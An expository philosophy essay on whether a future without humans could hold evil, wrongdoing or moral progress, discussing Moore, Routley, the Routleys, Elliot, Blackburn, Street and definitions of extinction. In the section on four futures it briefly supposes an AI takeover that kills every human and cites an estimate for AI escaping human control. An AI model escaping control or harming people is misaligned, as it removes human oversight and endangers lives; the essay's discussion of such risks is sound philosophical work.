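# Moral catastrophe and moral progress in a future without humans

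## The question and the distinctions it turns on

Most ethical writing on human extinction is about how bad it would be for humanity to end. Two related questions are whether the world afterwards, without humans, could still contain great and lasting evil, and whether anything there could count as moral progress. The answers draw on ethics, the study of what makes an outcome bad or an act wrong, and on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true.

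In one possible future, an engineered virus kills the last human being some time in the next century. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that pathogens cross less easily between distantly related species, so the virus would probably spare most other animals. Deer, rats and crows carry on, and some of them starve each winter as they did before. In a second future, machines that people built survive too, keep their own power stations running and pursue whatever goals they have. In a third, a disaster sterilises the planet and nothing remains. What could still go morally wrong in each of these worlds?

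### Agents, patients and valuers

The question is difficult partly because humans fill several moral roles at once, and other beings may fill only some of them.

A moral agent is a being that can recognise moral reasons, act on them and bear responsibility for what it does, as an ordinary adult can. A moral patient is a being whose treatment or welfare matters morally, whether or not it is a moral agent. A newborn baby is a moral patient because other people can wrong her, but she is not yet a moral agent. A valuer is a being for which some things matter or count as worth seeking, whether or not it can make moral judgements. A fox hunting for food is a valuer, even though it does not judge whether it ought to eat its prey.

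Philosophers disagree about which beings are moral patients. According to Mogensen's survey, many hold that a being has moral status if and only if it is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Some think consciousness might be enough, even without such feelings. Others would include a being that has preferences but no conscious experience. A minority extends moral status to all living organisms, including those without minds, such as oaks.

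These disagreements matter more once humans are gone. A forest with no animals contains no moral patients if sentience is the test, but a great many if being alive is enough. On the sentience view, a machine that had no feelings but understood why cruelty is wrong, and refrained from it for that reason, would be a moral agent but not a moral patient, though such a machine may not be possible. Philosophers also disagree about how much each patient counts. Some give a mouse's pain the same weight as an equally intense human pain, while others rank beings by status and give the mouse less weight, which would reduce what is at stake in a world of animals.

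Moynihan, a historian of ideas, writes that humans may not be the only valuable things in the universe but are the only "evaluators" so far known. By an evaluator he means a being that can respond to an impartial demand to make the world better and can correct its beliefs about how to do so, which is close to a moral agent. The fox is not an evaluator in this sense, but it is still a valuer, a being to which things matter. Valuers could therefore remain even if every evaluator were lost.

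### Bad outcomes and wrongdoing

Suppose an earthquake kills 30,000 people in one city and soldiers murder 30,000 in another, and the victims are of the same ages, suffer as much and leave as many mourners. Counted in deaths and suffering, the two outcomes are equally bad, though someone who thinks injustice in itself makes a world worse would consider the massacre worse. The massacre has to involve wrongdoing, which is an act or omission by a moral agent that breaches what the agent ought to do. The earthquake deaths don't have to, because an earthquake is not a moral agent. If builders in the first city had knowingly left the steel out of the apartment blocks, that disaster would also involve wrongdoing by the builders.

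An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. Mogensen assumes that axiology bears on what people ought to do, but he allows that other considerations may matter too. For instance, someone might be obliged to keep a promise even if breaking it would do slightly more good. An outcome can also be dreadful without anyone having acted wrongly, if nobody could have prevented it.

A bad outcome, in this sense, is a state of the world that is worse than it could be, whether or not anyone is to blame. Whether an outcome is bad therefore depends on what it is compared with. Mogensen compares possible histories that share the actual past and differ in whether humanity has died out by some future date. He also raises a puzzle about the alternative to extinction. If a virus that killed everyone in March had not done so, perhaps the most similar alternative is that it would have killed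 everyone in April, which makes extinction in March look like hardly any loss. Similarly, a pedestrian killed by a bus might otherwise have died of her injuries a few weeks later, yet few people conclude that her death was no great harm to her. The interesting comparison is with a life, or a human future, that continues well beyond those few weeks.

Someone who calls a planet of animals "bad" could mean that it is worse than a planet of thriving humans or that it is worse than bare rock. It might be worse than the humans' planet and still be better than bare rock. If its suffering outweighs everything good in it, it might be worse than both.

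"Moral catastrophe" has a narrow sense and a broad one. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, uses the phrase for wrongdoing that meets three conditions: it is serious (closer to death or slavery than to insult), it is large in scale, and many members of a society share responsibility for it. Williams distinguishes this from the "material catastrophe" that the victims suffer. By his definition, a society of slaveholders undergoes a moral catastrophe even if its members sincerely think they are in the right. An earthquake that flattens a city does not qualify, and neither does anything that happens in a world without agents, however much its animals suffer. That follows from the definition and leaves open how bad the animals' suffering would be. In the broad sense, a moral catastrophe is any very large evil, and anyone using the phrase this way has to specify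 whether the evil lies in the outcome, the wrongdoing or both.

### Four futures without humans

At least four quite different worlds could follow the death of the last human.

In a lifeless world nothing feels, wants or chooses anything. The extinction of one species would not be enough to produce such a world. A runaway greenhouse effect that boiled off the oceans might come close, although Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), thinks it is probably physically impossible for human activity to trigger one.

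The virus in the opening case leads to a world of animals, which has plenty of valuers and, on most views, moral patients, but presumably no moral agents.

A machine civilisation is one run by artificial systems that have outlasted their makers. It is an open question whether these systems would be moral agents, moral patients, both or neither, and much depends on the answer.

In the remaining future, another intelligent species appears. It might evolve on Earth, from apes or a less likely ancestor, or arrive from elsewhere.

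Writers often use "extinction" for all of these. The philosopher William MacAskill expected the word to confuse people in an online debate in March 2025, so he separated two meanings. Human extinction is the end of *Homo sapiens* and everything in its lineage, including descendant species, post-humans and uploads (human minds copied onto computers). Total extinction is the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, so a surviving machine civilisation would avert it. "Intelligent" here has to mean something like able to build a civilisation, because otherwise the survival of animals such as crows would also avert total extinction.

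| What remains after the last human | Human extinction? | Total extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing alive, and no machines | Yes | Yes |
| Animals, with no intelligent species ever to follow | Yes | Yes |
| A machine civilisation that humans built | Yes | No |
| A new intelligent species that evolved on Earth | Yes | No |
| An intelligent species from another planet | Yes | Yes |

The last row looks odd. Visitors from another star might be thoughtful, just and fully responsible for what they do, but if they arrived on an empty Earth, total extinction would still have occurred, because they did not originate here. A machine civilisation, by contrast, averts total extinction even if no machine in it can recognise a moral reason. We therefore cannot tell from either term whether moral agents exist.

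It is also unclear who counts as human. On MacAskill's definition, humans would not be extinct on a planet of uploads with minds much like ours, and Mogensen agrees that many people would value such a planet very differently from the empty Earth usually pictured. He adds that the right boundary depends on why one cares. Someone who wants to conserve humanity as an existing thing of value will probably exclude descendants who have become radically alien, while someone who cares about which values govern the future may include them, provided they became alien for good reasons.

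The choice of term also changes what people appear to disagree about. If "extinction" means total extinction, an AI takeover that kills every human does not count, because intelligent life from Earth continues. Work to prevent the takeover then counts as improving the future, though many people would have counted it as ensuring survival. MacAskill warned that someone could vote for "improving the future" in his debate and mean preventing machines from wiping out humanity.

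Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning extinction or the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, at about one in six. The New York Review of Books, in its review of *The Precipice*, lists his estimates for individual risks: one in ten for artificial intelligence that escapes human control, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, one in a thousand for nuclear war and at most one in 10,000 for all natural causes together. On those figures, roughly three fifths of the danger comes from AI, which could leave machines behind, and a fifth from engineered pandemics, which would probably leave animals. Although Ord calls the case for the AI risk speculative, and his figure includes outcomes in which some humans live on, it would be a mistake to picture a future without humans only as an empty planet.

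### How the question arose

For most of history the question would have made little sense. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, Moynihan (2020) writes that old stories about the end of the world gave that end a moral point, and that value survived it in gods, an afterlife or a world reborn. Plato described the cataclysms that had swept away earlier humanities as episodes in an endless cycle. Lucretius thought that humankind could perish and that time would make up for the loss. Moynihan calls this belief the indestructibility of value. It held that people could cause local gains and losses without changing the total.

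The belief persisted after the discovery that stars and planets can die. In 1686 the French writer Fontenelle was confident that new stars replace the ones that disappear, and many naturalists said much the same about species. The belief weakened in the eighteenth century. Buffon wondered which animals would inherit the Earth, and in the 1770s d'Holbach wrote that if the planet were destroyed, our species would vanish with it for good. Moynihan considers Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) the first proper depiction of humanity dying out while the rest of nature goes on. In 1874 the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick described allowing human extinction as the greatest of conceivable crimes from a utilitarian standpoint.

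Moynihan tells this as a story of people discovering that value depends on what they do and that they can therefore lose it. *Elites Against Extinction*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, faults his book-length version for never mentioning eugenics. The history also lends little support to the claim that no value would remain without humans to recognise it. That claim is much stronger than the claim that human action can raise or lower the amount of value in the world.

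The modern argument began with the debate over nuclear weapons. In April 1958 the American philosopher Sidney Hook published "Foreign Policy for Survival" in the magazine *The New Leader*. BRACERS (2004), the catalogue of Russell's archives, records that the magazine wrote to Bertrand Russell about the article three days later. The issue of 26 May carried Russell's reply and Hook's answer to it. Russell argued that even a worldwide totalitarian victory would be far better than a war that destroyed humanity, because despotisms end, as earlier dark ages did, while extinction is permanent. Hook objected to the idea of a duty to people not yet born, which seemed to him to imply "millions of souls extending into eternity waiting to be born". He wrote that he did not share that theology, and that such souls, if they existed, might find bodies elsewhere.

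Moynihan thinks it is Hook's "elsewhere" that sounds like theology, since it trusts the heavens to make up for the loss. That is a fair criticism of the aside, but it doesn't address Hook's main worry, which is to whom the duty would be owed. Russell doesn't need to settle that question, because he claims only that extinction is the worse outcome, and an outcome can be worse without wronging anyone in particular. Hook also didn't think he was choosing extinction, because he was convinced that readiness to fight with nuclear weapons would prevent the war. McMahan (1986) later observed that no actual policy offered a simple choice between Soviet domination and nuclear war, though he still saw some use in comparing the two outcomes.

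Parfit (1984) gave the comparison its best-known form, near the end of *Reasons and Persons*. He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. He supposed that most people see the larger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that possible history were a single day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. The survivors of a war that killed 99% could still have the rest of that history.

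Parfit was probably right about what most people believe. *The psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) studied 2,507 participants drawn from the British and American public and from British students. It found that people want to prevent extinction but do not regard it as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that falls just short of it. This is evidence about what people believe, and Parfit argued that this belief is mistaken.

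Parfit expected agreement from classical utilitarians, who would regret the happiness that would never exist, and from people who care more about "ideal goods", in which he included the sciences, the arts and moral progress. Both arguments measure the loss by what human history would have contained. Neither argument covers what might follow humans, and the size of the loss could look very different if the war left bare rock, a planet of animals or a successor able to carry on some of what humans had begun.

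Three questions follow. Can a future without humans be bad, and could it contain wrongdoing as well as misfortune? Can moral progress continue there, and if so, who or what would bring it about? How should the answers affect the choice between preventing extinction and improving the futures in which humanity survives?

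## Whether a world can be good or bad with nobody to judge it

A future without humans can contain evil only if something can be bad with nobody there to think so. Some philosophers think it obviously can, just as a mountain can be high with nobody to climb it. Others think that calling a world bad when nobody is there to judge it makes as little sense as calling a joke funny on a planet where nothing has ever laughed. Two thought experiments have shaped the dispute, one about a pair of worlds that nobody will ever see and one about the last man alive.

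### Moore's two worlds

Sidgwick, who thought allowing extinction was the greatest of conceivable crimes, also wrote that no one would consider it rational to aim at beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore disagreed. In *Principia Ethica* (1903) he asked readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers, trees, sunsets and whatever else they most admired on Earth, and then the ugliest world possible, a heap of filth with no redeeming feature. No human has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody will enjoy the first or hate the second. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that anyone who could produce either world would do well to choose the beautiful one.

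Moore called this way of thinking the method of isolation, which *The Last Man* (Lamb, 2018) explains. To find out whether something has intrinsic value, meaning value for its own sake rather than as a means to something else, one imagines it existing entirely alone and asks whether its existence would still be good. To rank two things, one imagines each alone and compares the answers. Isolation excludes usefulness from the judgment. Nobody can cut down the trees in Moore's beautiful world for timber or walk among them, so if that world is better, it must be better in itself.

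Moore's readers may not be able to perform his thought experiment. Anyone who pictures the beautiful world and the ugly one is in a way looking at them, so it is hard to be sure whether they prefer the beautiful world itself or the experience of picturing it. Moore also excludes only human beings and does not discuss what animals might feel in either world. Sidgwick's fuller statement had allowed that goodness might require only "some consciousness or feeling", so his theory already covered animals such as a starving deer.

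Later in the same 1903 book, Moore called the value of unseen beauty so small as to be negligible next to the value of being conscious of beauty. By 1912 he had come to think that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained both feeling and some other form of consciousness, and in 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having some experience. On this later view, a lifeless Earth could not be good, however beautiful, though an Earth with deer might be if a deer counts as somebody who has experiences.

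In 1912 Moore changed his mind about which things are good, but he did not conclude that things become good because somebody judges them to be. A person can consistently hold that only experiences have value and that their value does not depend on anyone's opinion. Similarly, only living things can be healthy, but a doctor's opinion does not make them healthy.

### The last man

Seventy years after Moore, Routley (1973), in *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*, imagined the last survivor of the collapse of the world system. This man kills every living thing he can reach, animal or plant, and the reader may assume he does so painlessly. He harms no other people, because there are none and never will be any. Routley thought the man still acts wrongly.

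Routley meant the example to refute what he took to be a core principle of Western ethics, that people may do as they wish as long as they do not harm others and are unlikely to do themselves irreparable harm. Lamb lays out the reasoning in three steps. If the principle is correct, the last man does nothing impermissible. But he does do something impermissible. Therefore the principle is incorrect.

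Routley's second example, the last people, addresses the possibility that the wrongness lies in the last man's motive, since he seems to be killing everything for no good reason. The last people are numerous, but radiation has left them sterile, and they know that nobody will come after them. They humanely kill every wild animal, empty the seas of fish, farm all the arable land intensively and replace the remaining forests with quarries or plantations. They may believe that this is the way to salvation, or be meeting reasonable needs, or be keeping themselves from worrying about the end. Routley thought they had behaved badly even if they had the best of reasons. When the American philosopher J. Baird Callicott discussed the example in 1979, he had the last people act out of bitterness. As Lamb points out, this loses the feature that makes the example interesting, which is that readers have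 to judge whether the forests and animals could matter more than the real benefits that people get from destroying them.

Hook had objected to the idea that we have duties to people who do not yet exist, and someone could object in the same way to a duty to trees. Routley answered that mutilating a tree can be wrong even if the tree has no right not to be mutilated. So the last man could have obligations concerning the forest without owing the forest anything.

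Don Mannison, a philosopher at the University of Queensland, agreed that the principle permits the last man to kill, but was not convinced that the killing is wrong. He asked what anyone could say to a person who did not feel that it was wrong. A survey showing that most people condemn the last man would not help, because Routley has to show that condemning him is right, not just common. That demand is reasonable, and it also applies to Moore's two worlds.

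The example is also limited as a test of worlds without humans because the last man is still alive. He is a moral agent while he acts, so a reader can condemn the act as wanton or arrogant without deciding whether the planet he leaves is worse than the one he found. Lamb mentions a version in which the last man arranges for the killing to begin shortly after his own death. The damage then happens in a world without people, but a reader can still condemn him for arranging it.

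The philosopher Janna Thompson imagined that aliens had caused the great extinction at the end of the Cretaceous by using the Earth to test neutron bombs. After several million years new plants and animals had established themselves, and she thought it would be hard to argue that these later environments were any less valuable than the earlier ones. By similar reasoning, the last people might do no wrong in wrecking much of their planet, provided they left enough for life to recover. Lamb replies that the aliens would have acted wrongly whatever happened afterwards. If he is right, the wrongness of the destruction doesn't depend on how good the world is in the long run, so we can't infer from a verdict on the last man whether the world after him is good or bad.

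### Valuers in other possible worlds

In 1973 Routley did not explain what made the destruction wrong. In a long 1980 paper, he and the philosopher Val Routley (later Val Plumwood) wrote that it was wrong because the last man destroys things of intrinsic value. They also offered an account of how such things could have value with nobody left to value them, using the idea of a possible world, which is a complete way that things could be or could have been. On their view, value always depends on a valuer in some possible world, but not necessarily in the world that has the value. A world containing only a rich variety of plants can be a fine one because a valuer in another possible world, who need not actually exist, could assess it as fine.

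Hyde (2018), in *Is There a Need for Intrinsic Values in Conservation Biology?*, compares value with colour to explain one way things could be valuable with nobody to judge them. On a standard account, an object is red if it would look red to normal observers in normal conditions, so a tomato in a closed cupboard is red although nobody is looking at it. Likewise, a forest might be valuable because suitably informed valuers would value it, even if none were around. Routley once found the comparison useful but later rejected it, preferring to compare value with shape, which he thought was harder to reduce to an effect on observers.

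Any account of this kind has difficulty saying which possible valuers count, since some possible beings must admire a planet of rubble. The Routleys answered that a ruined valley does not become valuable because a property developer's spokesman admires it. In their view, what has value determines which valuers are relevant. Lamb reads this as putting the valuable things first and the possible valuers second. That excludes the spokesman, but it also makes it harder to see what the possible valuer contributes to the explanation.

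Weber (2011) argues in *The Modal Last Man* that appealing to possible people misses the point of Routley's example, which was to show that trees have value completely independently of people. He therefore imagines a modal last man ("modal" means concerning possibility), who is the only person in any possible world and spends his remaining time killing all the trees. Weber thinks that anyone who condemns the original last man should condemn this one too, although no other possible person could give the trees their value. Routley, who worked on non-classical logic, might have looked for valuers in impossible worlds, which are ways that things could not be. Weber would then introduce the ultramodal last man, who is the only person in any world, possible or impossible.

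In a comment on Weber's post, Lamb replied that Routley required only that it be possible for someone to recognise a thing's intrinsic value and defend it with a theory. Weber's story describes value that nobody could possibly recognise. Insisting on such value means saying that it is entirely objective, which Routley denied. Lamb agreed that the modal last man acts wrongly, but said he made that judgement as an actual man thinking about a possible situation. Weber conceded that he was insisting on "a blunt objectivism".

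Weber's *Intrinsic Value and the Last Last Man* (2017) turned the exchange into a dilemma. If the last man is too close to human concerns, his case cannot show that nature has value of its own, but if he is too far from them, words such as "valuable" lose their meaning. Weber argues that the ultramodal version solves the dilemma with the help of Routley's metaphysics and non-classical logic, so the solution will appeal mainly to philosophers who already accept impossible worlds. The modal and ultramodal cases remove the valuers in the background but keep the last man himself, so they still don't describe a world without an agent.

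### Does value come down to human interests?

Many people suspect that value is ultimately a matter of what is good for human beings. If so, nothing that happens after the last human could matter. In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), Routley and Routley set out the argument they thought lay behind this conviction, supplying the premises themselves because they had not found it fully stated anywhere. In slightly simpler words, their argument is as follows.

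- A. The preferences of valuers determine what has value.
- B. The interests of valuers determine their preferences.
- C. Valuers are humans (or, in a variant, persons).
- D. Therefore, human interests determine what has value.

The Routleys accept that D follows from A, B and C, so they dispute the premises. They think A needs revising, because people can prefer what they value less. A man may prefer watching another hour of television to visiting his mother, even though he thinks the visit is more valuable. The Routleys therefore replace preferences with the value rankings of appropriate valuers. In their notes they add that these may be ideal valuers who never exist, so what is valuable could differ from what all actual people, past, present and future, would prefer.

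They also doubt C. At best it happens to be true, and it is probably false, since some valuers may not be human and not all humans are valuers. Replacing "humans" with "persons" or "animals" makes the premise easier to defend, but D is then no longer the claim that only human interests count.

The Routleys consider B the real mistake, and they compare it with a familiar argument for egoism. The egoist observes that people always act on their own preferences and concludes that they always act in their own interest. Most philosophers reject this, because a preference can be mine without being for my benefit. Someone who campaigns to save a wilderness she never expects to see acts on her own values, yet she may gain nothing from its survival. The Routleys make the same reply about groups. Humans as a group can value restraint in whaling or mining, although more whale meat and oil now would better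 serve their selfish interests.

A defender of B can insist that the campaigner must have an interest in the wilderness, perhaps satisfaction in knowing it is there. The Routleys answer that if "interest" covers whatever a person values, then B is true but trivial, and D means only that valuers' values determine what has value. If "interest" has its ordinary meaning of advantage, D is a striking claim but B is false. They think the argument seems persuasive because people shift from one meaning to the other without noticing.

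Hyde makes the same distinction by saying that something may be valued *by* us without being valuable *for* us. People may value cassowaries, the large flightless birds of northern Australia, because they attract tourists and help forests regenerate. They may also care whether cassowaries exist even if the birds bring people no benefit. Humans could therefore be the source of all value without being the only things that have value.

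The Routleys also attack two quicker arguments for the same conclusion. The first defines value as benefit to someone and takes "someone" to mean a human being. They reply that this is like a club justifying its exclusion of certain people by pointing to its own membership rules. The second appeals to a characteristic that sets humans apart. This characteristic would have to belong to all properly functioning humans, including infants, and to nothing else, and explain why creatures without it are mere instruments. The Routleys consider more than thirty candidates and find that none meets these requirements, including moral responsibility, which babies lack.

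Things cannot all be valuable only as means. Whatever is useful is useful for something, and this chain must end in something valuable for its own sake if it is to justify anything. As Hyde says, the disagreement is then about how far intrinsic value extends, not whether there is any.

The 1979 argument is persuasive against the view that only benefits to humans can matter. It shows that "value depends on valuers" and "value depends on what is good for humans" are different claims. It doesn't show that value could exist without any valuers, and the Routleys did not intend it to, since they kept a repaired version of premise A. It takes further argument to decide whether value depends on valuers and, if it does, whether the valuers have to live in the world that has the value.

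### Realism

*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a Harvard course handout, uses the philosopher Sharon Street's definition of realism as the view that at least some normative facts hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Normative facts are facts about what is good or bad, or about what there is reason to do. If a deer's starvation is bad independently of our attitudes, it is bad whether it happens before or after the last human dies.

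Realism by itself leaves open what is good or bad. The American environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston found value in living things as such. A tree has no feelings, but it heals its wounds, resists disease and makes seeds, so Rolston thought it has a good of its own, whether or not a human notices it. On this view, a sterilised Earth is worse than one with only plants. Ernest Partridge, another American philosopher, thought that values need a being to whom things matter, and nothing matters to a tree. A realist can accept part of Partridge's point by holding that only the lives of beings with feelings can go well or badly. She would then find nothing good or bad in a world of trees, but she would still regard an animal's pain as bad whatever anyone thought of it.

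The standard objection to realism is that it is hard to see how anyone could know what is valuable. Physical objects have mass whether or not anyone weighs them, but people can find out about mass with their senses and instruments, and they have no obvious sense organ for value. The Routleys thought that a realist would have to rely on a special moral intuition, and that nobody had satisfactorily explained one. Hyde compares this to the puzzle of how mathematicians know anything about numbers if numbers exist outside space and time.

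J. L. Mackie objected that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe. The Routleys, though not realists themselves, thought this a poor argument. They suggested that it works just as well with "transfinite ordinals" (the infinite numbers of set theory) in place of "values", yet nobody takes it to refute set theory. However, Mackie was also troubled by the idea that a fact could by itself give everyone a reason to act, and no ordinal number is supposed to do that.

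Street's own case against realism starts from evolution. Natural selection shaped what people value, and it would have favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those attitudes matched any independent facts. Realists have replies, but the objection is serious. It applies to realism in general, though, not specifically to worlds without humans. If realists can explain how we know that pain is bad today, they have nothing more to explain about how it could be bad later with nobody to know it.

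The same goes for nihilism, the view that there are no normative facts at all. A nihilist denies that the starvation of deer on an Earth without people is bad, but she also denies that a famine in a crowded city is bad. Her view doesn't support the idea that things matter now and will stop mattering when we are gone.

### Judging the later world by present attitudes

That thought does follow from the simplest kind of subjectivism, on which things in a world have value only if someone in that world values them. Mannison endorsed something close to this when he wrote that a world without valuers is for that reason a world without values. On this view, if no valuers remain after the last man dies, a rainforest he leaves behind has no more value than bare rock.

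The Australian philosopher Robert Elliot thought a subjectivist could still find value in a world without people. In a paper first given in 1978, he agreed that value enters the world only through beings who value things, but he denied that the valuer and the valued thing must exist at the same time. Somebody only has to value the thing at some time. On this view, if people alive now value the continued existence of forests, forests can have value in a thousand years even if nobody is left. In *Faking Nature* (1997), he extended this to worlds that never come about. He argued that if evolution had produced complex organisms but no conscious ones, the result would still have had intrinsic value, because he, in the actual world, values such a world when he thinks about it.

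Views like Elliot's are sometimes called indexed, because the verdict on any world refers to the attitudes of the people judging it. Similarly, "tomorrow" picks out a day by reference to the day on which someone says it. Callicott also came to hold that value comes from human valuing, but he insisted that people can value other species for the species' own sake. On this view, our extinction would remove the source of value, but the animals left behind would not necessarily lose their value.

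Simon Blackburn, the British philosopher who coined the term "quasi-realism", reaches a similar verdict by a different argument. He holds that a moral judgement expresses an attitude and does not report a fact, but that we are still entitled to call such judgements true or false. In *Spreading the Word* (1984) he considered someone who says that if people had different feelings, it would be right to kick dogs. Blackburn takes this as a moral claim, and a bad one, because what makes kicking dogs wrong is what it does to the dog. The same reasoning applies to an Earth without people. Someone who asks whether a deer's starvation would still be bad if nobody disapproved of it is asking for a moral judgement. Those of us who object to the hunger will answer that it would be, because the deer would be just as hungry.

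Elliot and Blackburn differ over what makes the deer's starvation bad. In his 1978 paper, Elliot held that the valuer alone determines a thing's value. Blackburn would reject that explanation and say the starvation is bad because of what it does to the deer. Both can condemn a future with nobody left to judge it, and neither has to assume a special faculty for detecting values.

The weakness of the indexed view is that it ties value to what actual valuers happen to care about. Routley thought human preferences too narrow a basis for value, since the fate of a species would then depend on what people had learned or watched on television. Elliot can say that blue whales would still have had value in a world where nobody cared about them, because he judges that world by actual attitudes, and people do care about whales. But something that no actual being ever values has no value on his account,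 whereas the Routleys' possible valuers leave room for it to have some. Lamb raises a further problem about disagreement. If some people value a wilderness for its own sake and others detest it, then either the wilderness is both valuable and vile, or it is valuable for the first group and vile for the second. We cannot work out how to add these attitudes together from the bare claim that valuing creates value. A quasi-realist is better placed, since he can say that those who detest the wilderness are wrong. He would admit that in saying so he takes a side in the dispute and does not judge it from outside.

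### Street's constructivism

Street offers the most systematic attempt to explain value through valuing. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) sets out her theory before criticising it. Street holds that things are valuable because beings value them, not the other way round. She still wants to allow for truth and error, and relies on a procedure to do so.

The procedure starts from the non-moral facts and a being's standpoint, which is Street's term for everything the being values or judges itself to have reason to do. It then applies rules that, in her view, are part of what it is to value anything. Suppose a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately and knows that only a plane will get her there in time. If she claimed in full awareness to have no reason to board a plane, Street would deny that she really judged that she must get to Rome.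 Under this procedure, a being has a reason to do something when the judgement that it has that reason "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of its other judgements, which roughly means that it follows from them and from the facts.

Street illustrates this with two simple organisms, one that values only its own survival and one that values only its own death. Both come across a plant that they don't know is poisonous. The first organism has a reason not to eat the plant, and the second has a reason to eat it. If the plant were nutritious, their reasons would be reversed. Each organism can therefore be mistaken about what it has reason to do, because it can be mistaken about the plant. But the second organism is not mistaken in valuing death, because no standard outside its own standpoint could show it to be wrong.

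One of Greif's five objections bears on the distant future. He argues that the theory does not allow people to evaluate their distant past and future selves. The theory might have that result because, if a woman's reasons at the age of six came from what she valued then, her values at sixty set no standard for them. Greif's objection could be extended to say that the theory cannot evaluate a world without valuers, though he does not claim this himself. The extension is tempting because a lifeless planet contains no standpoints, so the theory's procedure has nothing to start from and yields no reasons for anyone there.

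Street could answer that the relevant standpoint is ours. According to Greif, she assumes that all talk of good and bad can be translated into talk about reasons. Calling a sterilised Earth bad could then mean that people living now have reason to prevent it, as anyone who values the continuation of life does. Anyone who cares about what happens after her death can give this answer, and it makes Street's position resemble Elliot's. It also has the same disadvantage as in the case of the two organisms. A person whose deepest wish was for a dead planet would have reason to bring one about, and Street could say he was mistaken only if the wish clashed with his other values. Greif concludes that the theory is a kind of individual relativism.

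Greif also objects that Street's theory may contain something that valuers did not put there. Suppose Joe values his long-term health but also enjoys smoking, which gives him reasons both to quit and to continue. Street resolves such conflicts by giving priority to the person's most strongly held values. Greif asks whether this rule is part of what valuing is. If Joe starts from the weaker value and keeps smoking, he may be valuing badly, but he is surely still valuing. The rule then looks like a substantive claim about how people ought to reason.

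The Harvard handout makes a related point using a judgement about someone else. Suppose Ann judges that Bob has conclusive reason to be in Rome. Her judgement may imply that Bob should board a plane, but it doesn't follow that Bob in fact has any reason to board one. Even when the judgement is about oneself, we need a further claim to get from what it implies to what someone really has reason to do, and according to the handout that claim is itself normative. If so, Street must either derive it from somebody's valuing or accept one normative truth that would still hold if there were no valuers left.

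### Animals as valuers

The hardest cases so far have been worlds with no valuers. An engineered virus would probably leave behind a world with no moral judges, whom Moynihan calls evaluators, but with valuers still in it, such as foxes that seek food and deer that try to escape them.

Whether this is enough for value depends on what valuing requires. In one place Street equates valuing something with judging that one has a reason to promote it, and a deer probably does not make judgements about reasons. But her list of evaluative attitudes, as the Harvard handout gives it, also includes desires and the unreflective tendency to experience something as counting in favour of an action. A deer in pain may well have attitudes of that sort. Her two organisms each have a single value and little else, which also suggests that valuing does not require much. If animals can value things, even a strict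 subjectivist has to admit that some things in a world of animals are bad for those animals.

Pain is the most plausible example of something that is bad even when nobody judges it to be. Hyde remarks that the badness of pain does not seem to come from anything further, such as a bad result. A deer with a broken leg does not need the concept of badness to be driven to escape its pain, and neither does a human baby. Few people would say that a baby's pain becomes bad only when an adult judges it to be.

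It is harder to conclude from this that the world as a whole is bad. The deer's weakness is bad for the deer and good for the wolf that catches it. If value comes only from what each animal cares about, there may be no fact about whether the wolf's gain makes up for the deer's loss, for the same reason that Lamb found no way to add up the attitudes of people who disagree about a wilderness. Neither animal cares about the total. An overall verdict needs a standard for weighing one life against another, and that standard must come either from facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, which realists believe exist, or from people who judge the later world in advance. The verdict would also depend heavily on how much the animals would suffer.

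Most of the theories allow that a lifeless planet with nothing good or bad on it can still be worse than a planet of thriving creatures. The exceptions are nihilism and the form of subjectivism that requires a valuer in the world being judged, because on that form of subjectivism a lifeless planet cannot be ranked as better or worse than any other. The table shows what each theory implies for the two simplest futures without humans.

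| Theory | A lifeless world | A world of animals |
|---|---|---|
| Realism, if beauty or life has value in itself | Perhaps slightly good if beautiful, but worse for the loss of life | Good in some ways and bad in others |
| Realism, if only experiences have value | Neither good nor bad in itself | Good or bad depending on what the animals feel |
| Subjectivism that requires a valuer in the same world | No value of any kind | Things are good or bad for the animals if they count as valuers, with no clear total |
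| Indexed views and quasi-realism | Good or bad by the standards of those judging it now | Good or bad by the standards of those judging it now |
| The Routleys' possible valuers | Good or bad if a suitable possible valuer would assess it so | Good or bad if a suitable possible valuer would assess it so |
| Street's constructivism | No reasons for anyone there, though people now may have reason to prevent it | Reasons for the animals if they count as valuers, and perhaps reasons for people now |
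| Nihilism | Neither good nor bad | Neither good nor bad |

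## Whether there can be wrongdoing or moral error with no agents left

A wolf that pulls down a deer hurts it badly, and so does a hunter who wounds one for fun and leaves it to die. The deer's pain may be bad in both cases, but only the hunter has done wrong, because he could have recognised the pain as a reason not to shoot. The wolf might have chased a different deer, but it could not have decided against killing on moral grounds.

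Wrongdoing requires someone who could have done otherwise for a reason. Philosophers disagree about what "could have done otherwise" means, and some doubt that anyone ever could have. If the doubters are right, no one has ever done wrong, so extinction would not end wrongdoing.

Moral error requires someone who holds a belief. Suppose a pamphlet defending slavery survives in a library after the last human has died. If there are moral truths, its claims are still false, but nobody is in error, because nobody believes them. Even among living people, moral error and wrongdoing can occur separately. For example, a slaveholder may know that slavery is wrong, and someone who thinks it is right may never own a slave.

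No new wrongdoing or moral error can occur once there are no moral agents left, including any machines able to act on moral reasons. This leaves open the status of wrongs that people committed while they were alive, some of which may do their damage much later.

### A bomb with a hundred-year timer

Imagine a man in the last human generation who knows that nobody will come after it. He buries a bomb in a valley and sets the timer for a hundred years. The last human dies forty years later. When the bomb explodes, it burns a herd of deer, none of which was alive when he set the timer.

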